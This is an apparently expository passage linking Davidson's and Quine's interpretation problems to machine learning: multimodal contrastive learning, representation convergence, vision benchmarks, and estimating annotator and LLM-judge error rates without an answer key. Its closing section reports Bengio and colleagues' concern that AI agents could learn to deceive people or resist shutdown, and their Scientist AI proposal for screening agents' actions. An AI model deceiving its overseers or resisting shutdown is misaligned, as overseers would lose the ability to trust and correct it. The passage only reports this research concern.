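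The leading models are now multimodal, so the text-only model is mainly a theoretical contrast, though it still helps show what pictures add. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that included pictures. It used only single questions so that the results wouldn't depend on outside tools, which current models can also use.

### Matching captions with pictures

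Many multimodal systems, including CLIP, use contrastive learning, the method Vong and colleagues applied to one child's recordings. One network processes pictures and another processes captions, and together they learn to match each picture with its own caption.

Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, analyse a simplified version of this goal. Let g₁(x₁) be the vector for a picture x₁ and g₂(x₂) the vector for its caption x₂. When there are very many wrong captions to choose from, training comes close to minimising

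> E‖g₁(x₁) − g₂(x₂)‖ − ½ [H(g₁(x₁)) + H(g₂(x₂))].

The first term is the average distance between the vectors of a matched pair. H is entropy, which is larger when the vectors are spread more evenly over the available space. Without the entropy terms, the networks could match every pair perfectly by giving every input the same vector.

From text, a learner can work out how often each sentence occurs. From captioned pictures, it can also work out how often each sentence occurs with each kind of picture. Suppose "Rex barks" makes up 30% of the sentences about the farm and 30% of those about the office, but the farm captions go with pictures of a dog with its mouth open and the office captions with pictures of a flashing alarm. The pictures then distinguish two uses that the sentence's frequency doesn't. They still can't rule out the shifted names on the farm, which a visitor there couldn't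 rule out either.

### Recovering what two records share

Would unlimited pairs of this kind reveal their common cause? Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, trace the mathematics to 1936, when the statistician Harold Hotelling looked for the combinations of two sets of measurements that correlate most strongly. One of his examples was schoolchildren's reading and arithmetic scores.

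An example from engineering resembles Davidson's triangle. Two mobile phone masts each receive strong signals from nearby phones, and both receive faint signals from phones near the boundary between them. Either recording alone is mostly interference from the nearby phones. But each mast receives very little from the phones close to the other, so a receiver can isolate the faint signals as a group by comparing the recordings for what they have in common, however strong the interference is.

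In general, a single kind of record, such as pictures, is not enough to identify the quantities behind it. Suppose two independent quantities lie behind every picture, each following a bell curve with the same spread. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points. Rotating the cloud by any angle gives two new coordinates that are also independent bell curves, so pictures alone can't show which pair produced them. If the process that produces the pictures could be any smooth function, the same problem arises for other independent, continuous quantities, because they can be stretched into bell curves, rotated and stretched back.

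von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, showed how a second record helps. They considered pairs made up of a picture and an altered copy, for example one with different colours. They divided the latent variables behind each pair into content **c**, which stays the same, and style **s**, which may change. If f is the process that turns these variables into a picture, then

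> x = f(**c**, **s**) and x̃ = f(**c**, **s̃**).

They proved that a network g that keeps the vectors of each pair together, while spreading the vectors out as much as possible, satisfies

> g(x) = h(**c**) for some invertible function h.

An invertible function can be undone, so the vector contains all the information in **c** and nothing else. The content is identifiable up to h, meaning that unlimited data would determine everything about the content except which h the network has applied.

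Daunhawer and colleagues extended the result to records of different kinds, such as photographs and captions. Each kind has its own process, f₁ or f₂, and its own private variables, **m**₁ or **m**₂:

> x₁ = f₁(**c**, **s**, **m**₁) and x₂ = f₂(**c**, **s̃**, **m**₂), and training gives g₁(x₁) = g₂(x₂) = h(**c**).

Suppose the picture's vector depended on the position of a lamp that captions never mention. Moving the lamp would then change the picture's vector but not the caption's. Both networks therefore have to leave the lamp's position out of their vectors to keep pairs together. They also have to use everything the picture and caption share to spread the vectors out.

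In simulations, Daunhawer and colleagues could predict at least 95% of the variation in the shared variables from the learned vectors, and none of the variation in the private ones. They also rendered scenes containing an object such as a cow or a teapot, with captions that always gave its shape and position. The vectors captured both unless they had too few dimensions, and mostly left out the object's rotation and the colour of the background. The vectors also retained some information about which of five kinds of phrase the caption used, which a classifier could identify 48–80% of the time. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to the proof's assumption that all the latent variables are continuous. That assumption is a limitation for a theory of captions, because words are discrete.

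*Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) allows any number of records, each of which depends on only some of the latent variables. A group of records identifies the variables that all of them depend on, again up to an invertible function. For example, suppose a photograph depends on an animal's size, colour and distance, a sound recording on its size, distance and mood, and a caption on its size and colour. The photograph and the recording share size and distance, the photograph and the caption share size and colour, and all three share only size.

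This partly solves the aspect problem, since a further record sensitive to different features narrows down which features the records have in common. But the theory starts from a list of features and doesn't explain why size should count as one when some odd mixture of size and colour should not.

### What an invertible function leaves open

Suppose a weather station measures temperature and wind, and a diarist who lives nearby writes about both every day. Each quantity is scaled from 0 to 1, and all combinations are equally common. Learner A recovers temperature and wind as they are. Learner B treats each day as a point on a square and rotates the points near the centre by 90 degrees. The rotation shrinks further out and reaches zero well before the edge.

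| Day | Temperature, wind | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Warm, average wind | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.7 |
| Average temperature, windy | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.5 |
| Hot, average wind | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.5 |

Each learner gives a day's station reading and diary entry the same pair of numbers, and spreads the days evenly over the square. The two therefore do equally well on the training objective, and more days of the same kind won't change that. Yet neither of Learner B's numbers is the temperature. Someone who knew the temperature on enough days could work out how to convert B's numbers into A's, much as researchers supply the real longitudes when they fit a probe.

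Recent work reduces this freedom by assuming more. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) assumes a particular pattern in how each observation can be predicted from earlier ones, and proves that the only remaining freedom is an affine transformation, which can stretch, turn or shift the variables but not bend them. *Hierarchical Contrastive Learning for Multimodal Data* (2026) leaves only rotations and reflections. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) assumes that the latent variables have few causal links and recovers each variable separately, which would rule out Learner B's mixture.

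Even separate recovery doesn't distinguish what the diarist believes from what she means. Suppose she writes "25 degrees" whenever the station measures 20. Her thermometer may be faulty, in which case she wrongly believes it is 25 degrees. Or she may use a scale that starts five degrees lower, in which case she is right. The pairs of readings and entries are identical in both cases, so the learner recovers the same variable. Choosing between the two explanations requires other evidence about the diarist or something like the principle of correspondence, which would favour the unusual scale.

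The distance problem also returns. If the diarist's belief and the liquid in her thermometer both always rise and fall with the temperature, each of the three is an invertible function of each of the others. A proof that identifies the shared variable up to an invertible function doesn't determine which of the three it is.

### Captions that are wrong or incomplete

The diarist always makes the same error, but most errors in captions vary. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite a large collection of videos in which more than half of the captions didn't match their clips. They study captions that omit facts and captions that randomly alter them. In their example, a picture of a large black cat has a caption that describes the cat as red and omits its size.

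They prove that, under an idealised form of training, the vectors depend only on the variables that captions neither omit nor alter. If captions regularly leave out size and sometimes get colour wrong, the vectors represent only shape. The ideal learner stops representing colour instead of using the pictures to identify which captions get it wrong, so it has nothing to compare the word "red" with.

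Actual networks seem to be less strict. In Daunhawer and colleagues' rendered scenes, the colour word depended partly on a randomly chosen palette, and the vectors still captured some information about colour when they had spare dimensions. A network like this could detect that "red" is an odd word for a black cat, but it would then have to determine whether the writer was mistaken, joking or using "red" in an unusual way.

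Cai and colleagues also assume that the alterations are random. If every writer called black cats "red", "red" would appear with black cats as reliably as "black" does now, and the pictures would look just like those from a community in which "red" means black.

### A camera and a writer instead of two creatures

A captioned photograph of a cow resembles Davidson's triangle. The camera and the writer take the place of the two creatures, and the cow is the common cause of the photograph and the caption. A model trained on such photographs is more like a child who overhears other people talking, because neither the camera nor the writer responds to the model.

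The camera's image is a proximal cause, like the light on Karla's retinas. The proofs get from the image to the cow by assuming that f₁ is invertible, so that each picture determines every variable that went into it. This assumption excludes the kind of case that Davidson used to explain error, since a front view of painted boards could be identical to a front view of a cow. Whatever the picture and caption share must be computable from the picture alone, so it has to be the same for the boards and the cow. A photograph from the side would reveal the wooden props, but a defender of the proximal reading could add that photograph to the long disjunction of images that go with "cow".

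*Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities* (2026) defends invertibility as an idealisation that has to hold only for data that actually occur. This is reasonable if fakes are rare, but it doesn't explain what makes them fakes. Ordinary noise is also a problem. Karakasis and Saad describe a 1973 result by Péter Gács and János Körner, who defined what two records have in common as what each determines exactly on its own. Most realistic pairs of noisy records have nothing in common in this sense. If fog makes a cow look as though it might be a horse, and the caption says only "an animal in the mist", you can't tell from either record which it was. In 1975 Aaron Wyner proposed a looser definition, in which the common part is a variable that, once known, leaves no remaining connection between the records, and the animal could meet this condition even in fog.

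A caption is an assertion, and its writer may be mistaken or joking. A camera image doesn't depend on the writer's beliefs or intentions in this way, so it is a useful check on the writer that another caption couldn't provide. But people decide where to point the camera and which pictures to publish, often with a caption already in mind.

Friday could hold up a lemon, but if nobody has photographed and captioned one, a model trained only on finished pairs of images and captions can't request one. It is limited to the contrasts people happened to record. A model that can question the writer or move the camera is in a better position.

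People also supply much of the similarity that the method relies on. In their experiments, von Kügelgen and colleagues chose how to alter each picture. When they only cropped the pictures tightly, the learned vectors captured the background colour almost perfectly, but predicted which of seven kinds of object was in the scene no better than chance. When they also distorted the colours, the vectors could be used to identify the kind of object every time, but revealed almost nothing about the background. Ludwig's objection about similarity applies here too, because the researchers built their own sense of similarity into the pairs.

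### Whether text and image models grow alike

Images would matter less if a text-only model came to organise things the same way as a model trained on pictures. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that this is happening. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes their hypothesis as the claim that networks' representations of different kinds of data become more similar as the networks grow, which suggests that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the idea behind it, that pictures and texts are both projections of the same world.

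The main test compares neighbours. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, researchers find the *k* pictures whose vectors are closest to it in an image model, and the *k* captions whose vectors are closest to its caption in a language model. The score is the average overlap:

> score = average over *i* of |N₁(*i*) ∩ N₂(*i*)| / *k*.

When *k* is 10, a picture scores 0.3 if three of its 10 nearest neighbours have captions that are also among the 10 nearest neighbours of its own caption. Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more closely with image models.

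Later tests have weakened the evidence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that larger models can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data to see how much similarity would arise by chance. Most of the increase with scale then disappeared on measures that compare the whole arrangement of vectors. The increase remained on measures of neighbours, but the models matched only in which things were close together, and still differed in how close they were.

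Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) think in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. As they added pictures, the score collapsed unless they raised *k* in proportion. Two models might agree in a small collection because both put a cow near other farm animals, but disagree in a larger one about which of a thousand cows are most alike. The researchers also found that, among recent language models, stronger ones no longer agree more with image models.

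Full agreement would not settle reference either, since a mirror image of the Earth keeps all the distances between cities the same. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that convergence doesn't fix what a representation is about, and suggests looking at how a system uses it in a task. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents came to agree closely with each other, yet could communicate about noise. Text and image models also have a common cause besides the world, since both learn from what people chose to write about or photograph.

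### How well current models see

A learner can use pictures to check what people write only if it sees the pictures correctly. Kelly and colleagues tested models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. The questions came in families of four close variants. When models had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models, and extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with errors on text. The researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong, so these figures don't show how often models misread ordinary pictures.

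Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) report much lower scores in *HumanSightBench*. The test had 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 65.6% of them correctly in at least one of three tries. No model scored above 27.5% on counting. Here too, the researchers had removed questions that models found easy.

The same model does better than people on some other visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about how things in real scenes relate, such as which of two objects is closer to a third, while people correctly answered 87.2%. On questions about whether things lay within a given distance, it scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different sets of questions. On simulated scenes, people did better than the standard models.

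A model can answer correctly without using the picture. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) removed the images from a set of spatial questions and retested three smaller models. Some scores held up because the models kept giving one answer that often happened to be correct. Davidson's interrogator would have caught this by checking whether the answers changed with the scene.

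A model's perceptual errors affect how it interprets other people. Suppose a caption correctly says that four mugs have no steam, but the model counts five. If it trusts its own count, it has to conclude that the writer made a mistake or uses "four" in an unusual way.

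## Separating a speaker's mistakes from a speaker's meaning

A better view of the mugs removes the model's own counting mistakes, but it doesn't show whether a writer who gives the wrong number miscounted or uses the number word in an unusual way.

A short formula shows why. Let *w* be the situation in front of a speaker, *b* a belief he forms about it and *u* a sentence he might utter. If the situation affects what he says only by affecting what he believes, then

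> P(*u* | *w*) = Σ P(*u* | *b*) P(*b* | *w*),

where the sum runs over all the beliefs he might form. P(*b* | *w*) describes how he forms beliefs, mistakes included. P(*u* | *b*) describes how he puts beliefs into words, which depends on what his words mean and on how ready he is to speak. An observer who watches for long enough can learn the total, P(*u* | *w*), as precisely as she likes. She can't work out the two factors from it.

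Suppose a speaker says "gavagai" in front of 72% of the small animals he sees, and only when he has a certain belief about them. He could reach 72% by forming the belief 90% of the time and saying the word in 80% of those cases, or by forming it 80% of the time and saying the word in 90% of those cases. The 72% rate also doesn't determine what the belief is about, which is a bigger problem.

### Rabbits, hares and small animals

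Imagine that an interpreter and a speaker look at 20 animals together:

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | 9 | 1 |
| Hares | 2 | 8 |

The speaker calls the 11 small animals "gavagai" and no others. On reading A, the word means *rabbit*, and he tells rabbits from hares by their size. He is then wrong about the two small hares and the large rabbit, or 3 of the 20 animals. On reading B, the word means *small long-eared animal*, and he is never wrong.

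Watching him with another thousand animals won't help us choose between the readings, because both predict that he will go on saying "gavagai" of the small ones. A small hare won't help either, since reading A also explains why he calls it "gavagai".

If the interpreter chooses the reading on which the speaker is wrong least often, she will choose B, even if A is true. She could do the same with any word by letting it mean whatever condition the speaker responds to. The principle of correspondence doesn't require this, since under it speakers need only be mostly right. A speaker who is right 17 times out of 20 is mostly right, so the principle allows both readings.

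Statistics can make B look much better supported than it is. Suppose the interpreter assumes that, under reading A, the speaker makes random mistakes about 15% of animals. The chance of exactly this record is then 0.15³ × 0.85¹⁷, or about 0.0002. Under reading B it is 1, so the record seems to favour B by about 4,700 to 1. All of this advantage comes from the assumption that his mistakes are random. If reading A includes the rule that he judges by size, it also gives the record a probability of 1, and the interpreter should be exactly as confident in each reading as she was before she met him. She may well have favoured A already, because languages usually have words for kinds of animals.

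### Changing what the speaker believes

In *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe Davidson's way out of the circle of belief and meaning as "holding one factor steady". An interpreter who can do more than watch can also intervene by changing one factor on purpose.

Hares are born with fur and open eyes, while rabbits are born hairless and blind. Suppose the speaker calls a small hare "gavagai", and the interpreter then lets him watch it give birth. He should take the word back if he meant *rabbit*, but keep it if he meant *small long-eared animal*, because the hare is still small. In the formula, the birth changes P(*b* | *w*) but not P(*u* | *b*). The large rabbit allows the reverse test, because under reading A he should start calling it "gavagai" once he has seen its young.

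The test assumes that the speaker interprets the evidence as we do. If he thinks that rabbits sometimes have furry young, he will keep the word even though he means *rabbit*. If he thinks the interpreter is hinting that he should use a different word, he may drop it even though he means *small long-eared animal*.

Let *r* be the probability that the speaker withdraws the word if A is true, and *s* the probability that he withdraws it if B is true. A withdrawal multiplies the odds of A against B by *r*/*s*. If *r* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.1, the odds become eight times as high. If *r* and *s* are equal, a withdrawal doesn't help the interpreter decide between A and B, and if *s* is larger, it is evidence for B.

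So the interpreter must still be charitable enough to assume that *r* is larger than *s*. This assumption is weaker than the principle of correspondence because it concerns how the speaker responds to one piece of evidence. It could hold even if he had been wrong about every animal he had ever seen. But she can't infer it from the record of what he has said. She can use several kinds of evidence, such as births, burrows and skeletons, so that her conclusion doesn't depend on his understanding any one of them.

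The test leaves some other readings possible. If "gavagai" meant *animal that looks like a rabbit, going by what we have seen so far*, the speaker would withdraw the word after the birth, just as he would if it meant *rabbit*. The interpreter can separate these two readings by asking whether what he said yesterday was true. If the word means *rabbit*, he was wrong and should say so, but if it is about how things look, what he said was true at the time.

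The same reasoning applies when developers use a language model as a judge to pick the better of two answers. Such judges often favour an answer because of where it appears. *BayesJudge* (2026) treats the logarithm of the odds that a judge picks the first answer as 2(θ + β), where θ is how much better the judge rates that answer and β is its bias towards the first position. One verdict gives evidence only about the sum. If the researchers swap the answers, the bias counts against that same answer and the log odds of the judge picking it become 2(θ − β), so they can solve for both θ and β.

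*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that researchers can't separate a judge's bias from its assessment of quality when the bias is tied to the answers themselves, such as a bias towards long ones. An answer keeps its length wherever it appears, so researchers can't tell from the verdicts whether the judge picked it for its length or its quality. Any correction then depends on their prior assumptions. The speaker who judges by size presents the same problem until the interpreter finds a way to change what the speaker believes about an animal without changing its size.

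### Asking, correcting and betting

The interpreter could also ask whether this gavagai would still be one if it grew very large. The speaker should say yes if he means *rabbit* and no if he means *small long-eared animal*. Asking only whether a gavagai can be large may not distinguish the two meanings, since a speaker who judges by size because he thinks that all rabbits are small would answer "no" even if he means *rabbit*. Hypothetical questions cover cases that nobody could arrange, but each answer is another utterance that depends on both what he believes and what his words mean.

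She could correct him by pointing at a small hare and saying "That's not a gavagai." If he means *rabbit*, he may ask how she can tell. If he means *small long-eared animal*, he will probably conclude that she hasn't learned the word.

A speaker might also give in when corrected, and it can be hard to tell why. Bennett, in *Davidson Review*, discusses a speaker who uses "connive" to mean *conspire*, though to connive at something is to ignore it on purpose. The hearer understands him but thinks he has made a mistake about the word. Suppose this speaker says that some guards connived with their prisoners. If we show him that the guards planned nothing with the prisoners, he will change his mind about the guards. If we show him a dictionary, he will say "conspired" instead but believe the same thing about the guards as before. He stops saying "connived" in both cases, so we need to look at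 what else changes.

A bet can reveal a belief without using the disputed word. Rabbits generally sleep in burrows and hares in the open. The interpreter could let the speaker set a net for an animal he has just seen and keep whatever he catches. If he sets the net in the open for a small hare while still calling it "gavagai", he probably doesn't mean *rabbit*. If he sets it at a burrow, he probably thinks the animal is a rabbit. That fits both reading A and reading B, since he could mistake a small hare for a rabbit and use "gavagai" only to comment on its size. The interpreter still has to compare the belief she infers from the bet with what he says about animals he takes to be large rabbits or small hares.

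Bets also depend on what people want. A speaker who dislikes crawling into burrows may set his net in the open whatever he thinks the animal is. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) models how people deal with this by inferring someone's goals, beliefs and plans together from what he does. The model matched people's judgments about others' goals and beliefs much better than models that left out mental states or models that left out plans. This is evidence that people use actions to work out beliefs, but it doesn't show that a person's actions always fit only one combination of beliefs and goals.

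### Several witnesses and no answer key

Another way to find mistakes is to compare what several people say about the same cases. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate without knowing any of the right answers. Their application was medical records. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, describe the procedure:

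1. Guess each patient's true condition, for example by taking the majority opinion.
2. Compare each observer with these guesses to get provisional error rates.
3. Use the error rates to improve the guesses, so that observers who seem reliable count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

Whether the data determine a single answer depends on the number of witnesses. Suppose that the truth in each case is yes or no, that each witness reports yes or no, and that the reports are independent given the truth. This means that among cases with the same true answer, one witness's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. The unknowns are the share of cases in which the truth is yes and two error rates for each witness, one for each kind of mistake. We can observe only how often each combination of reports occurs.

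| Witnesses | Unknowns | Observable quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Two witnesses can give four combinations of answers. The shares of these combinations must add up to one, so only three shares are free to vary, which isn't enough to determine five unknowns.

It is easiest to see what a third witness adds if each witness makes both kinds of mistake equally often. Let *p* be a witness's accuracy and let *e* = 2*p* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect witness and 0 for one who guesses. Two witnesses agree when both are right or both are wrong, and it follows that

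> 2 × (how often witnesses 1 and 2 agree) − 1 = *e*₁*e*₂.

Suppose they agree in 74% of cases, so that *e*₁*e*₂ = 0.48. They could be right 90% and 80% of the time, or 98% and 75%, among many other possibilities. Now a third witness agrees with the first in 66% of cases and with the second in 62%, so *e*₁*e*₃ = 0.32 and *e*₂*e*₃ = 0.24. Then

> *e*₁² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64.

We can calculate how often each witness is right without looking up any answers. If *e*₁ is 0.8, the first witness is right 90% of the time, and the other two are right 80% and 70%.

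But *e*₁ could also be −0.8. The witnesses would then be right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and every case we had taken for a yes would be a no. Statisticians call this label swapping, and more data of the same kind can't rule it out. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that we can do so by assuming that one chosen witness says yes more often when the truth is yes. This is much like the assumption that *r* is larger than *s*, and it is about the least charity an interpreter needs.

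Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) prove in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that three such reports generally settle all seven unknowns, up to a swap. "Generally" means that the exceptions would have probability zero if one chose the unknowns at random. For example, if the third witness only guesses, *e*₃ is 0 and the calculation above becomes 0 divided by 0. Witnesses who almost guess are not exceptions, but one would need a great deal of data to learn anything from them.

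Counting unknowns is also only a rough guide. Allman and colleagues cite a case with three possible truths and four yes-or-no reports, where 15 observable quantities do not determine 14 unknowns. Their result implies that five reports are enough for three or four possible truths. They assume that we know how many possible truths there are.

Two witnesses are sometimes enough to estimate how often each is wrong. Walter and Irwig describe two tests for tuberculosis given to people in two populations. There are six unknowns (the disease's prevalence in each population and two error rates for each test) and six observable quantities. The method works only if each test has the same error rates in both populations. Two authors who write about animals in two regions could provide similar evidence if each makes the same mistakes in both.

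The result for three reports also applies to a single speaker. A record of situations and utterances is like a table of two witnesses' reports, with the speaker's belief as the hidden truth, and it doesn't determine P(*u* | *b*) or P(*b* | *w*). Where he sets his net could serve as a third report if it depends on his belief and is otherwise unrelated to the situation and to what he says. With two possible beliefs, the three together would generally determine both probabilities, up to swapping the beliefs. They wouldn't determine whether the hidden belief is that the animal is a rabbit or that it is small. To decide that, the interpreter has to assume something about the speaker, for example that he knows where rabbits sleep.

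### Less accurate, or using different criteria

Walter and Irwig apply the method to three experienced readers who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. The readers were looking for thickening of the lining of the lungs (pleural thickening). Walter and Irwig estimate that 5.4% of the men had it.

| | Missed thickening that was there | Reported thickening that was not there |
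|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 23.5% | 1.1% |
| Reader 2 | 35.6% | 3.5% |
| Reader 3 | 25.1% | 1.0% |

The second reader seems to be the worst, though the estimates of missed cases have standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. Walter and Irwig say that he may be less accurate or may be using different diagnostic strategies, even though the organisers had tried to give all the readers the same definitions. If he is less accurate, he has false beliefs about the men's lungs, whereas if he is using different strategies, he may mean something different by "thickening", and the method gives him the same error rates in both cases.

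This is because the method has no independent access to the truth. It looks for a hidden yes-or-no condition that explains how often the reports agree. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies a related model to panels of language models that judge answers. The paper therefore describes its hidden quantity as a preference that the judges share, and uses the true answers only to check the results.

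Suppose that three villagers all say "gavagai" of exactly the 11 small animals. They agree perfectly, so the natural solution is that none of them ever makes a mistake and that the hidden condition is being small, which in effect selects reading B. If they all meant *rabbit* and judged by size, they would all be wrong about the same three animals, and their reports would not be independent given the truth. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) makes the general point that this kind of independence requires errors to come from pure mistakes or inattention, and not from systematic biases related to the material, such as a whole community's habit of judging rabbits by size.

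### Copying and shared mistakes

Authors read each other, so their mistakes are often not independent. In the example with three witnesses, suppose the third simply copies the first. They now agree in every case, and each agrees with the second witness in 74% of cases. The calculation for the first witness becomes

> *e*₁² = (0.48 × 1) / 0.48 = 1.

The first witness, who is right 90% of the time, now seems infallible, and so does the copyist. The second witness's estimated accuracy falls from 80% to 74%, although only the group she is compared with has changed. Walter and Irwig warn of the same effect among doctors. Those with similar training may misclassify the same patients, which makes an independent colleague look less skilled. They add that with four or more observers one can test whether the errors are independent, but the test may miss real dependence.

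Sources that share many false values have probably copied. *Data Fusion* (2015) points out that two independent websites may well give the same true value, but are unlikely to give the same false values. Detecting copying this way requires knowing which values are false, so programs estimate the truth and the copying together, updating each in light of the other. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that copying can be more complex, as when several sources copy from the same one, or when a source copies from another that has itself copied.

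When two authors use a word in the same unusual sense, it looks as if one copied the other. If two old books call the whale a fish, one author may have copied the other's mistake, or both may have used "fish" in a broader sense. A program that looks for shared false values would flag either case as possible copying.

A large number of authors is therefore worth less than it seems. For numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the standard way of measuring this to the statistician Leslie Kish. If the errors of *n* authors all have a correlation of ρ with each other, then averaging their estimates is as good as averaging

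> *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred authors are worth fewer than five.

Language models share a lot of training text, and their errors are strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong options are tempting to anyone, but a method that assumes independent errors goes wrong whatever the cause.

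Shared mistakes also make majority votes less reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but you couldn't tell from the votes which one to trust.

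One response is to model the dependence between judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) adds terms for each pair's tendency to vote alike, which can vary with the true answer. This still assumes a particular form of dependence. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) observes that agreement alone can't show whether models reached their answers independently.

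Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, ask what we can learn if we assume nothing about dependence. Suppose several models label texts as toxic or not, and we want to know what share of the texts is really toxic. The share could be anything from 0 to 100%, because each pattern of labels might be exactly as common among toxic texts as among the rest, in which case the labels contain no information about toxicity. This is still possible if we assume that toxic texts get at least as many "toxic" labels as the rest.

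Outside information about a model's accuracy narrows the possible range for the true share of toxic responses. In the paper's example, GPT-4 labelled 56.2% of 1,000 responses as toxic. Judged against experts' labels, it caught 79.5% of the toxic responses and correctly cleared 87.1% of the others. If we know only that it catches at least 79.5% of toxic responses, the toxic share can be at most 0.562 / 0.795, or 70.7%. If we know only that it clears at least 87.1% of the others, the share must be at least 49.7%. The experts' figure was 65%. These bounds hold however the models' errors are related, but calculating them requires an answer key for at least some cases. The key also depends on what the experts mean by "toxic", so a model with a different standard would count as inaccurate.

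### Right and wrong answers in training text

A language model doesn't run Dawid and Skene's procedure, but it might learn something similar because doing so helps it predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) that false statements tend to occur together. If one claim on a page is that the moon landing was a hoax, the next is more likely to be false too, so a model can predict the text better by tracking whether the page is reliable.

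Researchers trained a small model on pairs of facts, such as the capital of one country followed by the capital of another. Either both answers were correct or both were random. The model first memorised the correct answers and later developed an internal signal for whether the first answer was correct, which it used to adjust its confidence about the second. In this setting, "correct" just means the answer that usually goes with the question, so the signal shows whether the first answer agrees with most of the training text.

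Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, pairs of events labelled "certainly false" occurred in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so if an article correctly reported that a strike did not take place, the strike would still be labelled "certainly false".

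In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether a model can favour right answers that are no more common than wrong ones. He trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. He then measured the share of probability a model gave to the correct solution, as opposed to all the wrong ones his program could have generated. A model that only reproduced what it had seen would score 50%.

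When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment scored 59.0%, and the smaller ones showed no preference for the truth. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, no model preferred the correct solutions, and scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the scores below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. The exception was a rule that changed only the first multiplication in each problem, against which the correct solutions scored 55.6%. These models are tiny by current standards, so the scores are weak evidence about how today's models treat errors. But the contrast fits what happens when several witnesses make mistakes, since random mistakes tend to cancel out while shared ones look like the truth.

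*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much models changed their answers after hearing a claim from a named source. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true claims, but no better at giving more weight to reliable sources. When the models were asked to rate the sources first, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the study's reliability scores, so they knew something about which sources to trust.

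Knowing that a source is unreliable doesn't reveal whether its author is mistaken or uses words with different meanings. For another experiment, Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". He counts the results as false, which they are in English. But someone who called France "Japan" and Paris "Tokyo" would write the same sentences and be right. If we could watch the writer travel to see the Eiffel Tower, we could tell from the city she went to whether she was mistaken or used the names differently.

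## Whether a learned world model tracks facts or only reports and readings

An observer who follows the writer to the Eiffel Tower can see where the tower is. A model has to infer its location from what people write and what instruments record, and it may learn to predict those records well without representing the facts behind them.

### Treating assertions as evidence

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI that would explain and predict the world without having goals in it. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of neural networks. He and his coauthors worry that AI agents could learn to deceive people or resist being shut down, either by imitating human writing or because training rewards them for results. Scientist AI would have a world model that generates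 theories to explain data and an inference machine that answers questions, and both would track their uncertainty. People could use it for research, or to screen AI agents' actions and block those that seemed too likely to cause harm.

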